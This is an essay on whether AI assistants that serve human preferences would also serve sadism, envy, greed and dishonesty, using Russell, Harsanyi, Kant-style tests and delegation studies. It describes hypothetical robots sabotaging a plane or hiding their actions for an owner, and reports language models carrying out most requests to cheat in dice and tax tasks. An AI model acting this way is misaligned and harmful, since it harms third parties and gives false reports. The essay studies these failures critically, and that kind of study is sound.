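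*Human Compatible* has an example of the second kind. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, whose owner, a "sadistic Harriet", enjoys other people's suffering. Robbie would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt people, and would have to report back to her, since she can enjoy only the suffering she knows about.

Many harmful requests come from people who don't care about others. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet has an anniversary dinner at seven and a meeting with a secretary-general at seven-thirty. Her robot, Robbie, resolves the conflict by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Harriet never asked for this, but a robot that considers only her preferences has no reason to avoid delaying the other passengers.

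Russell doubts that rules could control such a robot. Even if they prevented outright crimes, it would push into supermarket queues and walk past a heart-attack victim to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Legislators would have to pass new laws every day to close the loopholes it found. Making Harriet legally liable for the robot's actions would give it a reason to hide them.

### Adding up everyone's preferences

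Russell's main answer is that the machine should serve everybody by maximising the sum of all people's utilities, weighted equally. A person's utility is a number that measures how far things go as that person wants. The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical basis by proving that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone acting for a group must maximise some weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof also requires everyone to hold the same factual beliefs. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

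The sum of gains and losses counts against ordinary greed when the victims lose more than the culprit gains, as in the example of the official's assistant. But suppose the applicant is a property developer who will hardly notice the money. If the official gains 40 from the bribe and the developer loses 5, the sum is positive, which counts in favour of the bribe.

Critics say that a utilitarian machine would take a living person's organs to save five others. Russell answers that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. His answer suggests a similar argument against bribery, since widespread bribery also harms people who weren't involved in the bribes. This is a good argument against a practice of taking bribes, but a weaker one against a single bribe that nobody will ever discover, and a capable machine may be good at arranging secret bribes.

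Russell's stricter standard is that the machine should help the official without leaving anyone else worse off. This would forbid the developer's bribe regardless of how the gains and losses added up, but it would also forbid much else. For example, if two firms want to build on the same plot, any decision leaves one of them disappointed.

### When the sadist's gain is larger

To include people's feelings about each other, Russell divides a person's utility into two parts. Alice has her own well-being, *w*ᴬ, which covers things like food, warmth and safety. She also cares about Bob's well-being, *w*ᴮ, to a degree given by a caring factor, *C*ᴬᴮ:

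*U*ᴬ = *w*ᴬ + *C*ᴬᴮ*w*ᴮ

*U*ᴮ = *w*ᴮ + *C*ᴮᴬ*w*ᴬ

A positive factor means that Alice is glad when Bob does well, and zero means that she is selfish. A negative factor means that his suffering pleases her even when she gains nothing else from it, which Russell calls negative altruism. Adding the two lines gives

*U*ᴬ + *U*ᴮ = (1 + *C*ᴮᴬ)*w*ᴬ + (1 + *C*ᴬᴮ)*w*ᴮ.

Bob's well-being therefore counts for 1 + *C*ᴬᴮ in the machine's decisions. If *C*ᴬᴮ, Alice's factor, is −0.5, Bob's well-being counts for half as much as it would if she were indifferent to him. If the factor is below −1, his well-being counts negatively, and the machine can raise the total just by making him miserable.

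The table applies this to an invented act that lowers Bob's well-being by 10 and has no other direct effect. It shows the change in the total when the machine gives malicious pleasure full weight, half weight or none. The machine goes ahead if the result is positive.

| Who enjoys Bob's loss | Their combined pleasure | Full weight | Half weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, with a factor of −0.5 | 5 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |
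| Alice, with a factor of −1.5 | 15 | +5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 100 onlookers, each with a factor of −0.05 | 50 | +40 | +15 | −10 |

If the assistant gives everyone's preferences equal weight, Bob is protected when Alice's wish to hurt him is weaker than his wish not to be hurt, but not when it is stronger. He is in most danger from a crowd of onlookers, because their preferences can add up to outweigh his even if each of them dislikes him only slightly.

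The result also depends on comparing one person's pleasure with another's pain, and economists have long disputed whether this is possible. Russell thinks such comparisons are meaningful and that people's scales usually don't differ by very large factors. But here a change of only a factor of three in Alice's pleasure determines whether Bob is protected or hurt, and Alice would have a reason to exaggerate her pleasure.

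### Leaving malice out of the sum

Harsanyi's solution, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), was to ignore such pleasures by excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Russell quotes him as saying that "no amount of goodwill" towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Harsanyi added that an ill-willed person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be considered.

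In the two-person sum, this replaces a negative caring factor with zero. Alice's own well-being still counts in full, so the machine will cook her dinner and call her a doctor. But it gives no weight to her wish to see Bob suffer, so the act that hurts him is now worth −10.

Russell cautiously agrees with giving harmful preferences less weight, and told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could do this successfully. But less weight isn't always enough. In the table, half weight protects Bob from Alice but not from the 100 onlookers, for whom the weight would have to be below one fifth. With 1,000 onlookers, it would have to be below one fiftieth. Any fixed weight above zero fails if the crowd is large enough, so an unpopular minority is safe only if the weight is zero.

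Even if a machine ignores people's wishes to harm others, it can still favour selfish people over kind ones. Suppose Alice is selfish, while Bob is kind and cares about her well-being half as much as his own. Adding up their preferences gives her well-being a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1, so a machine with one dose of medicine will give it to her if both need it equally. Russell accepts that this may look unfair, but says that in this model Bob would be at peace with the outcome, as he would be if Alice were his newborn daughter. This argument is more convincing if Bob is Alice's father than if he is a kind employee and she is his selfish boss.

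Russell also argues that nobody would buy a robot that simply went wherever need was greatest. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry to find Robbie leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. He concludes that the robot needs some extra loyalty to its owner, but this also gives more weight to the owner's malice. If the robot gives Alice's utility three times the normal weight, Bob's well-being counts for 1 + 3*C*ᴬᴮ. Even for the milder Alice, whose factor is −0.5, this comes to −0.5, so the robot would treat harm to Bob as a benefit. Excluding malice fixes this problem but doesn't deal with greed, because an official's gain of 40, counted three times, still outweighs a loss of 60 to the applicants.

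### Envy, pride and revenge

Outright sadism may be rare, but Russell argues that negative altruism is common because envy and pride can also make people want others to be worse off. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and a child, but said he was fairly happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes similar attitudes in economic games, where some players give up their own money to make others worse off.

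Russell represents envy, *E*, and pride, *P*, as reactions to the gap between Alice's well-being and Bob's. Her utility becomes

*U*ᴬ = (1 + *E* + *P*)*w*ᴬ + (*C*ᴬᴮ − *E* − *P*)*w*ᴮ.

Envy and pride are therefore subtracted from her concern for him. If her caring factor is 0.3 and her envy and pride add up to 0.3, Bob's well-being drops out of the formula. She will then choose between her own well-being and his exactly as if she had no feelings about him. A machine designed to discard her envy and keep her concern could not detect either in those choices. Harsanyi's exclusion is easy to write into the equation, but it requires the machine to separate motives that can cancel each other out in behaviour.

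Russell warns that designers should think hard before ignoring pride and envy, because both are so widespread and perhaps so closely tied to self-esteem. An employee who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may be envious or may be objecting to an injustice, so a filter for envy could remove a legitimate complaint.

Revenge is another difficult case. A burglary victim who wants the burglar to suffer has a malicious preference by Harsanyi's definition, but punishment helps to deter wrongdoing. Russell suggests replacing revenge with a policy based on deterrence, which weighs the harm to the offender against the benefit to everyone else. The machine would then count the burglaries that a prison sentence prevents and ignore the victim's satisfaction.

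An AI could also come to act spitefully itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences as one possible source of this spite. It suggests filtering out human feedback that might favour spite, and not selecting AI systems by how far they outperform others.

### A test based on Kant

Any list of forbidden preferences will reflect the culture of the people who write it. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell suggests that a version of Kant's categorical imperative might avoid this. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. By the same reasoning, Russell suggests, a reward function that gives little or negative value to other people's well-being is inconsistent, because if everyone had it, nobody would obtain much reward.

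The test works well on the crueller Alice. If she and Bob both have a caring factor of −1.5 and a well-being of 10, each has a utility of 10 − 15 = −5. With factors of +0.5, each would have 15. The test works less clearly on indifference, because two people who ignore each other have a utility of 10 each, which is not bad. The case against indifference therefore depends on what indifferent people would do to one another.

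Some vicious aims pass the test. If everyone in a town, including a minority, wanted that minority driven out, driving it out would satisfy everyone. Real members of the minority would not want this, but the test is about a world in which they do. The philosopher R. M. Hare used the word "fanatics" for people who would sincerely accept their own persecution if they belonged to the hated group. Some harmless aims, such as wanting an Olympic gold medal above everything else, fail the test because hardly anyone could win one.

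The official's aim also passes, since every parent can want an educated child without getting in the others' way. The trouble lies in the bribes, so the test has to cover actions as well as aims. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, define a person who does whatever would give the best material result if everyone else did likewise. They find that when people's preferences are private, evolution favours mixtures of this morality and selfishness. If κ is the share of morality in the mixture, an action in an otherwise honest office is worth

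(1 − κ) × (result if only I do it) + κ × (result if everyone does it).

Suppose that taking bribes is worth 50 to an official if no one else does it, but −10 to each official if they all do it, because they must then pay bribes themselves. If an official gives weight κ to the second outcome and 1 − κ to the first, bribery is worth 50 − 60κ to him. Honesty is worth 0, so he will refuse bribes only if κ is above five sixths. A machine that copied the moderately moral people in this model would take bribes, while one built to consider only what happens if everyone does the same (κ = 1) would refuse.

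### From what people do to what is right

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to learning values from behaviour, because behaviour shows what people do and not what they ought to do. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz made an early version of this criticism of inverse reinforcement learning in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017). They argued that simple models of behaviour miss much of what makes an action right or wrong, including what happened earlier and what would have happened otherwise. For example, an official who accepts $50 from an applicant may be taking a bribe or being repaid for a loan.

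In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue that no number of observations can establish what someone ought to do without an ethical principle. They propose using ethical reasoning to supply a principle that turns each plan into a factual question, and observation to answer that question. Under one of their principles, which resembles Kant's, the question for the official who takes bribes to pay school fees might be whether bribes would still pay the fees if every official who needed money took them. A machine could study this by watching people, but it could not learn from watching them that the answer bears on whether taking bribes is wrong.

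Russell has a partial defence, because his machine learns only what people prefer from their behaviour, while its designers build in the aim of satisfying those preferences. This avoids the logical mistake, but the moral argument then depends entirely on that aim. If the aim is to satisfy every preference, the machine will try to satisfy the sadist's as well.

Another reply is that people also judge their own preferences. A participant in *help understanding preferences and evil* suggested that a machine could learn what people consider right from how they act when they are knowingly trying to do right. Russell has a similar idea, meta-preferences, which concerns the ways people would accept having their preferences changed.

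In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he or she would have with all the relevant facts and full use of them. A patient who wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it treats his pneumonia has an informed preference for medicine A. A drug addict who decides after careful thought to quit, and seeks medical help, has an informed preference for quitting, even if he gives in to the next craving.

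This deals well with mistaken and weak-willed people but does little about malicious ones, because a sadist may know exactly how much the victim suffers and want to hurt them for that reason. Another of Harsanyi's distinctions is more useful here. Heath (1988) quotes him as saying that each person has personal preferences, which favour that person and their associates, and moral preferences, which come from a serious attempt to give everyone's interests equal weight. Alice might enjoy hurting Bob and still admit, when she considers it impartially, that nobody should help her do it.

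Heath observes that purely moral judgements are very unlikely in real life. People who rate a stranger's conduct may come fairly close to making them. But what people sincerely approve of is still a fact about them, and societies have sincerely approved of slavery. A machine that correctly learned the moral preferences of such a society would still help to catch runaway slaves.

### Who decides which preferences count

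Russell writes that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to prefer. Excluding malice is such a decision, though few people would object to it, and excluding envy would be much more contentious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for assistance games. Companies cannot wait for a solution and already make such decisions when they write the principles their assistants follow.

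In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not be aligned to preferences, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and some values can't be traded off on a common scale. They would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. An assistant in a permit office would then refuse bribes because a permit clerk must not take them. It would not need to calculate how much the developer would miss the money or how much pleasure anyone would take in the developer's loss.

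This handles the bribe better than the sum does, and it gives Bob a say in the rules for machines that might hurt him. But agreement is hard to get. If everyone affected must consent, a sadist can block it, and if a majority is enough, the 100 onlookers can outvote Bob. Somebody still has to decide that certain objections don't count.

Such rules also matter only if the people who control the machines accept them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus argues that solving AI alignment may not lead to a good future, because some people have malevolent traits such as psychopathy and sadism. A machine that reliably did what its owner wanted would give such a person more power to do harm.

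### Cheating at dice through a machine

People who aren't sadists can still want a machine that behaves badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked volunteers to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some volunteers reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a simple machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

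| How the volunteer gave the reports | Honest volunteers |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of training data | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first. Köbis and colleagues think the method of instruction matters because people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. To cheat by writing a rule, a person has to state that a two should be reported as a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave those details to the machine.

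Part of the difference between the dial and the training data may come from the number of dishonest options. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have seemed honest 14% of the time, almost the same as the observed rate. A person choosing at random among the three sets of training data would have seemed honest 33% of the time. Random choice cannot explain the results for people who wrote rules, since most of them matched all six numbers correctly.

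Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. In this dice task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

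Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the rates may be quite different today. In the dice task, general reminders about honesty had little effect on most of the models. A flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best, but a developer would have to write a new one for every kind of task.

The behaviour of the human agents complicates the case against imitation. These ordinary people refused most of the requests for full cheating, so a machine that imitated them perfectly would have been safer in this experiment than one that followed its instructions.

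### Choosing bad examples on purpose

Köbis and colleagues recorded 96 people reporting their own die rolls for money. A machine learned from such records how far to raise its reports above the true numbers. Volunteers chose its training data from three sets of demonstrations: one honest, one with occasional cheating and one with a six reported every time. About half picked a dishonest set, although a separate group of participants mostly understood what a machine trained on each set would do.

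Filtering is meant to remove bad demonstrations that get into the training data by accident, so it does not help when the person who chooses the data wants them there. For example, a sales manager could fine-tune an assistant on letters from the company's five top salespeople without reading them. If those employees sell the most because they mislead customers, the assistant will learn to mislead customers without the manager having to ask for it.

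People may also choose a machine that is already dishonest. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by looking at its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment on sharing money, in which people tended to hire whichever agent would give the least away. As its title indicates, the paper's own experiment found that delegation encouraged prosocial behaviour, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Delegation may therefore do less damage when the person delegating would also suffer from the agent's selfishness.

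A machine that inferred the user's aims and served only them would not solve this problem, because it could take the choice of a dishonest data set as evidence that the user wants money more than accuracy. In the tax task, the money participants withheld would have gone to the Red Cross, so a machine that also considered the charity's interests would have had a reason to refuse.

Köbis and colleagues advise against any way of instructing machines that makes it easy for people to claim not to know what the machine will do. They also suggest that people should always have the option of doing the task themselves. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.
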